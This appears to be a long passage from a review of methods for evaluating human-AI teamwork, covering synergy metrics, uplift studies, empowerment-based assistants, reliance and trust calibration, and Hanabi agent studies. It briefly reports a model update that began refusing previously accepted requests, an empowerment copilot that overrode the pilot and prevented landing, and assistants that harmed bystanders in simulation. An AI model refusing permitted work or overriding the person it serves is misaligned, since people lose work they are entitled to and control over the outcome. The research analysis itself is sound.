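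Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring three things: the quality of the team's work, what happens to the person (including learning, mental effort and sense of control), and how smoothly the two work together. They sketch a first experiment in which programmers fix real problems from open-source software. Participants would work in one of four conditions:

- a person alone
- an AI system alone
- a person and an AI system working at the same time
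- a person and an AI system working at different times, for example with the person editing finished work

The researchers would record how many problems were solved in each condition, how long the work took, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI system. Participants would also solve new problems without AI before and after the session. This is a good design because the researchers could calculate synergy from the first two conditions and use the results of people working alone to see how much participants would have improved just through practice.

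### Cost, variability and subjectivity

Testing teams is slow and expensive, since researchers have to obtain ethical approval and recruit and pay participants. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share platforms and participants, and that not every model needs the full test. They suggest three tiers:

1. Test the AI system alone, as a cheap check of basic ability.
2. Test it with a substitute for the human partner, to improve the design quickly.
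3. Test it with real people before release, or when entering a new field.

*CentaurBench* is an example of the second tier. In seven work tasks, one language model writes advice for a weaker model, which then does the work. The weaker model stands in for a human worker, so the test has the same weaknesses as other tests that simulate people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulations probably understate fatigue, emotion and the variety of real users, and they don't want simulations to replace the third tier. Their reply on cost is reasonable for a company about to release a product to millions of people, but it is less helpful to a small research group that needs a hundred participants for every version of an agent.

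People also differ in skill, motivation and strategy, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest standard remedies, such as using larger samples and testing each participant in several conditions. They add that how well an agent adapts to different people is itself worth measuring. This is a strong reply, because testing an agent with identical simulated partners would give a more precise average but wouldn't reveal that the agent works well only with experts. Researchers still need to measure separately how good each participant is at using AI, or they may credit the agent for results that came from the participants' skill.

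Some object that measures of collaboration are subjective because people disagree about what good collaboration is. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can count specific behaviours, such as how often a team notices errors, and combine these counts with tested questionnaires. These methods measure the parts of collaboration but don't determine how much weight each part should have. A team that earns more points and a team in which the person feels more in control may both be good, and which is better depends on the person's goals. Publishing the measures separately is better than combining them into one score with arbitrary weights.

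### CentaurEval

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the one Kulveit and colleagues propose. They recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates, all regular users of AI coding tools. Over two sessions, each person attempted two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4. A solution succeeded only if it passed every hidden test within 60 minutes. Different people attempted each task alone and with Copilot, in equal numbers.

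People working alone passed 18.89% of the time, and people working with Copilot passed 31.11%. Copilot alone passed 0.67% of 450 tasks, or 2.89% when a researcher helped it past technical failures without giving hints. Because people alone did better than the agent alone, augmentation and synergy were both 12.22 percentage points. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007).

The gain was largest in the harder tasks. Each of these figures is out of 30 attempts:

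| Difficulty | Passed by people alone | Passed with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 13 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Hard | 2 | 7 |

In a questionnaire, 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the agent proposed. So for many of them, the agent seems to have done more than write routine code.

However, Luo and colleagues chose the tasks to produce this kind of result. They kept a task design only if the baseline model solved no more than 5% of its test versions and every other model they tried solved no more than 10%. They added vague requirements and diagrams to make the tasks hard for AI, and tedious coding to make them slow for people. The forum post *Cyborg evals* also recommends tasks that a person and an AI system can solve together but that are hard for the AI alone. This is a sensible way to study teamwork, because a person can add little to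 a task that the agent can already solve. CentaurEval therefore shows that some tasks produce synergy, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary programming.

The positive synergy may not last, either. Luo and colleagues tested models available in July 2025 and expect later agents to solve some of the tasks without help. Once an agent alone passes more than 31% of the tasks, synergy will remain positive only if people do better with it than they did with Copilot.

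### Threats to the validity of uplift studies

Researchers who study the effect of AI on human performance often call their experiments "human uplift studies". Most are randomised trials in which one group has access to an AI system and another doesn't, so they measure augmentation. The name is not ideal, because access to AI sometimes makes people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that some organisations also use "uplift" more narrowly. The UK AI Safety Institute, for example, used it to mean how much AI could help bad actors carry out harmful tasks.

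*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The problem most specific to AI was that the system can change during the experiment. One expert described a model that, after an update, began refusing requests it had previously accepted, and the researchers could no longer access the old version.

If an agent is updated during a study, the average joint score may not describe either version. For example, if half the participants use the agent before the update and average 80, and half use it afterwards and average 90, the overall average is 85. If the update reaches every condition at the same point, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If most participants in one condition take part after the update, the researchers may credit that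 condition with an improvement that came from the new version. Ideally, the developer would keep one version available until the study ends. Otherwise, researchers can record the version used in each session and spread every condition evenly over the study period.

People in the group without AI may also use it secretly. Suppose people score 60 alone and 85 with the agent, and one in five of the "alone" group cheats. That group's average rises to 65, and measured augmentation falls from 25 to 20. Researchers can block websites or lend participants restricted laptops. They can also let people admit to cheating after the study without penalty. Information can also spread between the groups, for example if students with access to AI pass on what they learned to classmates without it.

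Results also depend on the participants' skill with AI. A beginner may get little out of an agent that would help the same person a great deal after six months of practice. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and balance it between the groups, but the result still applies only to people with similar experience. The "without AI" condition can also differ between studies, because ordinary search engines and text editors now contain AI features.

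Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they are using an AI system, so participants' expectations may affect how well they do. This is easier to avoid when comparing agents with each other, because participants don't have to know which is which. Yang and colleagues took this approach with their three Overcooked agents.

Short, tightly controlled experiments reduce the risk of model updates and cheating, but they are less like ordinary use. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the experts had a median of 110 participants, and repeating one for a new model means recruiting a new group. A result can therefore be out of date by the time anyone uses it, even if it was correct for the model, people and tasks in the study.

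### Agents that work without people

Agents that will work without human help or correction are better tested alone. If a program will control a building's heating overnight, for example, its joint score with an engineer would measure an arrangement that nobody plans to use. The score could also hide failures, because the engineer would correct some mistakes during the test that would go uncorrected overnight.

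In the example of the reviewed answers, the agent scores 60 alone and 70 with the reviewer's help. If a buyer needs a score of at least 70 from an agent that will work unsupervised, the isolated test is the right one to use, because the team test would approve this agent even though it scores ten points too low on its own.

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that self-driving cars need thorough testing on their own, but point out that other drivers share the road, operators monitor the cars, and in some systems a person has to take over when the car reaches its limits. It therefore matters whether people will affect the result or be affected by it, even if nobody is at the controls. A system that relies on a person to take over needs to be tested with that person. The heating program can be tested without a human partner, but evaluators should still ask the people in the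 building whether they were cold.

Testing an agent alone is enough only if the test conditions resemble those in which the agent will work. KataGo did not need a human partner to play Go, but its rating still did not reflect its weakness against an unusual opponent. Adding a cooperative person to the test games would have been a poor way to find that weakness.

Calculating a team's synergy requires the agent's score when it works alone. In the 2026 update, more than 90% of the results lacked that score. Those experiments could show that people did better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

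## What the person gains

An agent can win a game while leaving its human partner with nothing to do. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a coin and an obstacle, where the agent is on one side of the obstacle and the person is on the other. Only the agent can move the obstacle. It can push the obstacle towards the person and take the coin, or pull the obstacle away so that the person can take it. The team completes the task with the same score either way, but a person who wanted to pick up the coin would care a great deal about who got it. Augmentation and synergy don't capture this difference because both are calculated from the joint score.

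Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar difference in Overcooked in *Who is Helping Whom?* They counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They treated a pass as constructive only if the item ended up in a delivered soup and didn't simply go back and forth. In the main study, 31 students played with published agents in the Counter Circuit layout, where one cook can do every step alone, and in Forced Coordination, where neither can.

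The joint score correlated strongly with the number of constructive passes in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81), but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The layout of Forced Coordination almost guarantees the high correlation, because three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup. At 20 points per soup, the averages work out at about four constructive passes per soup. The behaviour in Counter Circuit is more informative. People often began a pass there, but the four agents failed to complete between 70% and 98% of these passes.

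A person who puts an onion on the counter isn't always offering it to the agent, though, and people don't always want to cooperate. Someone who would rather manage their own pot loses nothing when the agent leaves the onion there. Researchers have to know what the person was trying to do to find out whether they are better off.

### Choosing the baseline

Measuring human gain requires a baseline condition as well as M, the measure of how far the person gets towards their own goals. In a two-player game, the researcher has to choose someone or something to replace the agent in the baseline, and the measured gain depends on that choice. Removing the agent without a replacement would leave a chess player with no opponent, and a cook alone in Cramped Room would be playing a different game, with nobody to wait for and nobody in the way.

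Take the invented agent Y, with which a person delivered five soups by their own hand, and suppose that delivering soup is what this person enjoys. The other numbers here are invented too:

| Partner in the baseline condition | Soups the person delivers with that partner | Gain from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6 | −1 |
| The older agent, X | 2 | +3 |
| A partner who stands still | 4 | +1 |

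All three gains are correct. A developer deciding whether to replace X with Y needs the comparison with X, and a player deciding whether to invite a friend needs the comparison with another person. The motionless partner comes closest to playing alone, but almost any working agent would show a gain over it. It takes up a square in a tight kitchen, and it leaves a team one player short in a five-against-five game.

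Some recent studies include people as a baseline. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), participants in three-player games rated both their human and AI teammates, and the human partners remained a strong baseline. In *F.A.C.U.L* (2025), 24 regular players of the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite* compared an AI companion that follows spoken-style commands with random human teammates, teammates controlled through a command wheel, and solo play. Overall, they most enjoyed playing with the AI companion and the random human teammates. The companion therefore improved on solo play, but its advantage over human strangers is much less clear. The researchers also chose participants who already had experience with the companion, which probably left out people who had tried it and given up.

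### Training an agent on human gain

Gao and colleagues at the games company Tencent built a baseline into an agent's training. Their game was *Honor of Kings*, in which two teams of five fight across a map and the first to destroy the crystal in the other team's base wins. They started from Wukong, a strong agent that had learned to win in all-agent teams.

To find out what players want, Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, to which they could add their own. A high MVP score, the game's rating of an individual's performance, got more votes than winning. The other three goals in the top five were taking part in team fights, collecting resources, and "highlights", such as killing two or more opponents in quick succession.

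The researchers turned the four goals other than winning into points. For example, a kill by the player added 1 point, a death subtracted 1, and a highlight added 2. The player's "human return" is the sum of these points from a given moment onwards, with later points counting slightly less.

The simplest way to use the points is to add them to the agent's ordinary reward. Gao and colleagues trained an agent this way and tested it with a program that imitates strong human players. The agent improved the simulated player's results on all four goals but won far fewer games, because it had learned to follow the player around the map for the entire match. Gao and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit. A strong player kills opponents without help, so an agent that only stays nearby collects points for kills it didn't contribute to.

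Their remedy was to subtract what the player would have achieved anyway. For an action a in a situation s, the human gain is

Δ(s, a) = (expected human return after a) − V₀(s),

where V₀(s) is the expected human return from the same situation with the original Wukong agents as teammates. Suppose the player can expect 4 more points with Wukong. If the new agent leaves a valuable monster for the player, and the player can then expect 7, the gain is 3. If the new agent tags along and the player still gets 4, the gain is 0.

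Training had two stages:

1. Wukong stayed fixed and played alongside the simulated player, while a network learned to estimate V₀(s).
2. That network stayed fixed, and a copy of Wukong trained further. Each update combined how much better than expected an action was for winning with how far its human gain exceeded the average positive gain in that situation. The human part had twice the weight. Half the games involved only agents, so that the new agent wouldn't forget how to win.

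In simulation, this agent did best on most of the four goals, followed the player less than the simple version did, and won only slightly less often than Wukong.

The formula clearly defines human gain, but subtracting V₀(s) may not be what fixed the agent. V₀(s) depends only on the situation, not on the action, and in this kind of reinforcement learning, subtracting such a quantity doesn't change the average direction of the updates. Ignoring actions that bring no gain could make a real difference, but the paper's text describes a filter on the agent's updates, while its pseudocode filters only the training of the network that estimates the average gain.

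### The test with 30 players

Half of the 30 players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches against a fixed team of programs, with either four Wukong agents or four gain-trained agents as teammates. The players did not know which kind they had. Gao and colleagues left out the agent that followed players around, because it won so rarely.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain-trained agents | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain-trained agents |
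|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in team fights | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience, rated 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

Players won less often with the gain-trained agents but did better on all four of their own goals and enjoyed the games more. The fall in the win rate is the least certain of these results. If the matches were split evenly between the agents, each win rate comes from 150 games, and the falls amount to eight games in one group and six in the other. Pooling the two groups gives a fall of 4.7 percentage points. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 3. But the simulated tests, with 10,000 games per agent,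 also showed a slight fall, so the gain-trained agents probably win a little less often.

If the figures are taken at face value, the top players won about one fewer game in every 19 and got about six more highlights. They rated the gain-trained agents much higher even though the researchers had told them to try to win and paid them $5 per match plus $2 for a victory. But the lost wins cost them only about 11 cents a match, and they were playing on accounts supplied for the experiment. Players with their own ranking at stake might have judged the trade differently.

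The goals are also open to question, because they came from a group vote and the agent pursued the same four for everyone, including players who had voted for something else. Because the agent trained on these goals, the higher scores mainly show that what it learned with a simulated player carried over to real ones. The ratings are better evidence that players valued the change.

Wukong is a rather weak baseline for a companion because it was never trained to benefit its partner. Human teammates would be a stronger one, and the rating scale allows a rough comparison with them. Gao and colleagues described a score of 3 for gaming experience as "close to teaming up with human teammates". By that standard, Wukong was about as good as human teammates for the top players and worse for the others, while the gain-trained agent was better than human teammates for both groups. But nobody in the experiment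 had human teammates, so players were comparing the agents with their memories of other games.

### Empowerment and inferred goals

Gao and colleagues could ask players what they wanted. An assistant that can't ask has two main alternatives. It can infer the person's goal from their actions, or it can try to increase the number of outcomes the person can bring about, whatever their goal is. Researchers call this ability empowerment.

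Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a situation s as

E(s) = max I(A; S | s),

where A is the person's next few actions, S is the situation they lead to, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the actions determine the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes within reach. A person boxed in on all sides can only stay put, which is one outcome, or 0 bits. If an assistant moves the boxes so that the person can reach eight squares, empowerment rises to 3 bits. Opening a second door into a room that the person can already enter adds nothing.

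The maximum scores the situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict what the person will do. Some researchers therefore use "effective" empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures how much the person's actual way of playing influences what happens next.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with inferred goals using a simulated person, who stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side. An assistant that couldn't see the person's goal moved the blocks. Each result comes from 100 trials, and step counts are averaged over only the successful ones.

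| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the person's goal worked better when the list of possible goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the two were stuck. *MindZero* (2026), which measures help by how much faster a simulated person finishes a building task, describes a similar trade-off. If the assistant waits too long to guess the goal, it can't help much, but if it guesses too early, it may help with the wrong thing.

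Du and colleagues then tested empowerment with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site with three thrusters. A copilot program could change the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received a reward for empowerment. Du and colleagues approximated empowerment by how widely the lander's position varied over ten random continuations. Players said that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. There was only weak evidence that it also increased their sense of control, as one might expect from empowerment. They rated their control higher with the second copilot, at an average of 4.7 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

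*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them has little influence on how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained the assistant to complete only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited in length.

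| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. This may be because it left the important decisions to them, as Ellis and colleagues believe, or because it interrupted less often and with less text. A useful control would be an assistant that made equally few and short suggestions but chose where to stop in some other way. The human results cover preferences, acceptances and deletions, but not whether people solved more problems.

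*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build a house in *Minecraft*, a block-building game, and tested it with people. The assistant couldn't see the plan for the house, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. It estimates which block belongs in each position from what the person has done so far, and uses those estimates to plan its moves. It also learns from corrections. When a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

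Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with an assistant trained by imitation, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero therefore looks better than no assistant or an older type of assistant, but worse than a human expert. A study with only one of these baselines would have missed much of this comparison.

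Counting fewer actions as a gain assumes the person wants the house finished with little effort. That is reasonable in this experiment, because Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a house to build. But many people play *Minecraft* because they enjoy building, and for them every block the assistant places could be a loss.

None of these three human tests compares empowerment with inferred goals, and the tasks and baselines differ too much to compare the results across studies. Du and colleagues' simulation suggests using inference when there are few plausible goals and empowerment when there are many, but AssistanceZero did well with an enormous number of possible goals. The houses have a lot in common, such as walls and roofs, so the assistant could make good guesses from a few blocks. How predictable the goals are probably matters more than how many there are.

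### Conflicting gains

For a player who wants only to win, M is the win rate, and the gain-trained agent in *Honor of Kings* probably makes things worse, because it gives up wins for extra highlights the player doesn't care about. Gao and colleagues added a setting that makes the agent pursue the player's other goals only while it estimates that the team's prospects are above a chosen threshold. In simulation, raising the threshold brought back wins but reduced the benefit to the other goals. This player could set the threshold to the maximum, at which the agent never gives up anything for the player's score.

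Empowerment is a poor measure for this player too. *Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from Daniel Polani, one of the researchers behind the empowerment concept. A footballer with the ball can send it in many directions, but has only one option when trying to score in front of an open goal. A teammate who tried to preserve the footballer's options at that moment would get in the way. Du and colleagues' copilot did something similar when they gave empowerment too much weight. It overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept the lander under control but prevented it from landing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, since pursuing one goal often limits a person's capacity to pursue others.

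A novice may want both to enjoy the game and to get better at it, and these goals can conflict. Gao and colleagues suggest using their agent in a teaching mode to keep new players interested, though everyone in their test had more than three years' experience. An agent that sets up kills and leaves monsters for a beginner could well make the game more enjoyable, but it could also deprive the beginner of practice at getting them without help. The beginner's score wouldn't reveal that lack of practice. In the test, top-30% players with gain-trained agents had a higher average MVP score (9.10) than top-1% players with Wukong (8.86), but that doesn't mean they had become better players.

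Enjoyment during the game and skill afterwards are two different values of M, and an agent can raise one while lowering the other, so it is better to report both and let the player choose. Empowerment has the same problem, because somebody has to choose how far ahead to look. A beginner has more options over the next ten seconds if the agent clears the way, but may have more over the next month if they learn to clear it themselves.

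A gain for one player can also come at another's expense. Each team in Gao and colleagues' test had one person and four agents, so no human teammate could lose out. With two people on the team, if the agent leaves a monster for one of them, the other can't have it. If one player's score rises by 3 and the other's falls by 2, the average gain of 0.5 doesn't show that the second player would have been better off with the old agent.

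Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes to help the user. They define the bystander's loss as

D = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant).

The reference might be an assistant that acts at random. D was positive, meaning there was a loss, in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. These percentages include any loss above zero, so they show how common the losses were, not how serious. All three characters were programs, and the bystander couldn't change its behaviour in response, whereas a person might walk another way or complain. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so the harm was not just a result of cramped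 spaces. Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm.

One response is to give the assistant an objective that includes everybody. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) draws on the theory of collective choice to propose a way to combine several people's power to achieve their possible goals. Anyone choosing such a formula has to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain, which is a question of fairness that measurement can't answer. Evaluators can at least show the conflict by putting two or more people on the same team and publishing each person's gain separately.

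## Trust, liking and perceived teamwork

A person can score well with an agent and still not want it as a partner. Researchers find out what people think of an agent by asking them, or by offering them a choice and recording what they do. Whether people trust an agent, whether they like it and whether they follow its advice are separate questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

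### Five separate quantities

Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do the right thing. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's actions or advice, whatever they believe about the agent.

Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a cook who thinks the agent is hopeless still has to use the onions it passes over the counter, because there are no others. In an open kitchen, a cook who trusts the agent completely might fill every pot without its help because they enjoy the work. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that trust ratings can't show whether people rely on the advice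 at the right moments.

The other three quantities are opinions too, but they are opinions about different things.

| Quantity | What the researcher wants to know | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the person believe the agent will do the right thing? | Rating scale |
| Reliance | Does the person act on what the agent does or recommends? | Share of advice followed or overridden |
| Liking | Would the person rather play with this agent than with another, or than alone? | Forced choice, or the option to play again |
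| Perceived competence | Does the person think the agent plays well? | Rating scale |
| Perceived teamwork | Does the person feel that the two of them are working together? | Several ratings added up |

A forced choice between two agents avoids the problem that some people rate everything highly, but it doesn't show whether the person liked either agent. Letting people choose between another round with the same agent and playing alone gives them a way to reject the agent.

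Reliance is harder to measure than it looks. If a person and an adviser both think a car costs $10,000, the person's final answer will match the advice even if they ignored it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that avoid this by asking for an answer before the person sees the advice. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the one the AI recommended. For numerical answers there is also the weight of advice, usually calculated as

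(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If someone first values a car at $10,000, sees advice of $14,000 and settles on $13,000, the weight given to the advice is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure like this. Having to answer first may make people think harder than they otherwise would, so these experiments could underestimate how much people normally rely on AI. The measures are also hard to apply to a game like Overcooked, in which the agent gives no advice. A researcher would have to look for other signs of reliance, such as whether the person leaves a pot for the agent to finish.

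People may not separate trust, liking and perceived teamwork as clearly as researchers do. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed one scale for how cooperative a partner seems and another for the feeling of being a team. They tested both with 94 students, who each played two games of Hanabi with a person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The students rated the human partner 4.1 on the six-point cooperativeness scale, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

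Ratings of cooperativeness and of being a team correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 in these games, and both were strongly related to perceived competence. A high "teamwork" score after two games may therefore reflect little more than a good general impression of the partner. Students' ratings of their own contribution hardly varied, at 4.5 with the person, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned one, which suggests that few students blamed themselves for a bad partnership.

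The students also learned whether each partner was a person or a program before they filled in the questionnaire. That knowledge could partly explain the human partner's small lead over the rule-based agent, but not the much larger gap between the two agents, since both were programs.

### Calibrated trust

More trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can actually do, and the clearest way to check is to sort decisions by whether the agent was right and whether the person relied on it:

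| | Person relies on the agent | Person doesn't rely on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Agent is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

People with a correct overall opinion of an agent can still accept its wrong recommendations or reject its correct ones. Someone may know that an agent is right three times out of four without knowing which recommendation is wrong.

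*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information about an AI system's reasoning helps. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the overall recommendation, while others also saw what the system had concluded from each source, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right in 75% of trials.

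People who saw only the recommendation followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the most detailed display, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. Per 100 trials, that works out as follows:

| | Recommendation only | Most detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 51 | 58 |
| Right advice, overridden | 24 | 17 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 11 | 9 |
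| Wrong advice, followed | 14 | 16 |

Good outcomes rose from 62 with the plain display to 67 with the detailed one because people followed more advice, both right and wrong, and most of the advice was right. They hardly improved at telling the two apart. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was about 12 percentage points with the plain display and 13 with the detailed one. Following every recommendation would have produced 75 good outcomes. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right less than about 47% of the time, the detailed display would make their results worse.

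The extra reliance came from trials in which the photographs and the specifications agreed. People treated agreement as confirmation. Agreement between two sources is normally evidence, but Mishra and colleagues had deliberately made it uninformative by keeping the system equally accurate whether or not its sources agreed. The more worrying finding is that visible conflict between the sources didn't change what people did or make them better at catching errors.

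People also over-rely on AI when they could easily check its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions and did worse. It adds that under-reliance gets less attention but can be just as harmful. Neither problem has a dependable remedy so far. Among the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to make reliance more appropriate helped in seven, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

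### Similar scores and a clear preference

Much of the interest in people's opinions of AI agents in games goes back to a small Hanabi experiment. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions, with an Other-Play agent. They expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it, because it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

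Participants' scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but in direct comparisons they favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, skill and reliability. The sample of 29 people was too small to establish that the scores were equal, but some individual results make it hard to attribute the preference to scores. Three participants each reached 24 points, one below the maximum, in a game with Other-Play. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

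The 19 players who considered themselves experts rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, although both groups rated SmartBot about the same. An expert's hint usually carries a meaning that a competent partner should pick up, and Other-Play often missed it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

The experiment also shows that a single questionnaire item can be misleading. Participants reported no clear difference in mental workload between the agents, but according to their comments, workload with Other-Play was often low because they had become frustrated and stopped trying to cooperate.

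### Eight agents and 241 people

The 2021 experiment did not show whether people dislike learned agents in general or only the one they played with. In 2025, Siu and colleagues tested eight agents with 241 people, each of whom played with two of them. Each person received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score, whereas in 2021 only the highest scorer received a bonus.

Three agents were rule-based: SmartBot, the weaker HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. The other five were trained with reinforcement learning. Three of these used off-belief learning, one used Other-Play, and one used Any-Play, which adds a reward for diversity. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

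Siu and colleagues describe the teamwork ratings of the two original agents, SmartBot and Other-Play, as comparable, a less clear-cut result than in 2021. Participants' experience may explain the difference. About two thirds of the 2021 participants considered themselves experts, and the novices in that study also rated the two agents similarly. Many of the 241 participants in the later study had never played Hanabi.

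The main aim was to find properties of an agent that predict what people will think of it. The researchers took properties they had already measured in games between agents and correlated them with the teamwork rating, which combines six answers about trust, predictability, mutual understanding, teamwork and expected future results. They calculated every correlation with and without RandomBot because it was so extreme on many measures.

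| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | not calculated | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
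| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The right-hand column, which excludes RandomBot, is more useful because it is unsurprising that people dislike a partner who plays at random. The correlations in that column are all weak or moderate. A correlation of 0.20 means that differences in the joint score account for about 4% of the variation in teamwork ratings.

Cross-play scores with agents from other methods barely predicted how people rated an agent's teamwork or how well they scored with it. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest cross-play scores, but people gave them low teamwork ratings and scored less with them than with the off-belief agents. Cross-play scores might predict better with a different pool of test partners, since they depend heavily on which agents are in the pool.

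Instantaneous coordination had the strongest correlation. It measures, as mutual information, how well one player's action predicts the partner's next one. Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer a middling value, because a partner who only reacts to the last move can't plan ahead. They therefore fitted a peaked curve to this measure and straight lines to the others. Such a curve always fits at least as well as a straight line, so the correlation may be stronger partly because of the extra flexibility. They gave no p-value for this correlation.

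### What seven agents can show

Most of the other correlations in the right-hand column have very small p-values, but they are problematic because each agent has a single self-play score, shared by everyone who played with it. The self-play score therefore takes only eight different values across all the ratings, or seven without RandomBot. The score for cross-play with the same training method takes only five values, since rule-based agents have no training method.

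The significance tests nevertheless treated each person's rating as a separate piece of evidence about the measure. Another thousand participants would give a more precise estimate of how people feel about these seven agents, and would make the p-values even smaller, but would add no information about other agents. The relevant sample size for testing whether agents with better self-play scores get better ratings in general is the number of agents. With seven agents, a correlation between their average ratings and some other property has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even before any correction for testing many properties.

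With so few agents, irrelevant properties can look important. The three off-belief agents, called OBL1, OBL2 and OBL4, have the shortest names of the seven and some of the highest ratings. Name length would probably correlate with teamwork ratings too, and with hundreds of ratings the correlation could easily be statistically significant. A better analysis would treat agents as a sample, as researchers treat participants, and would need many more agents.

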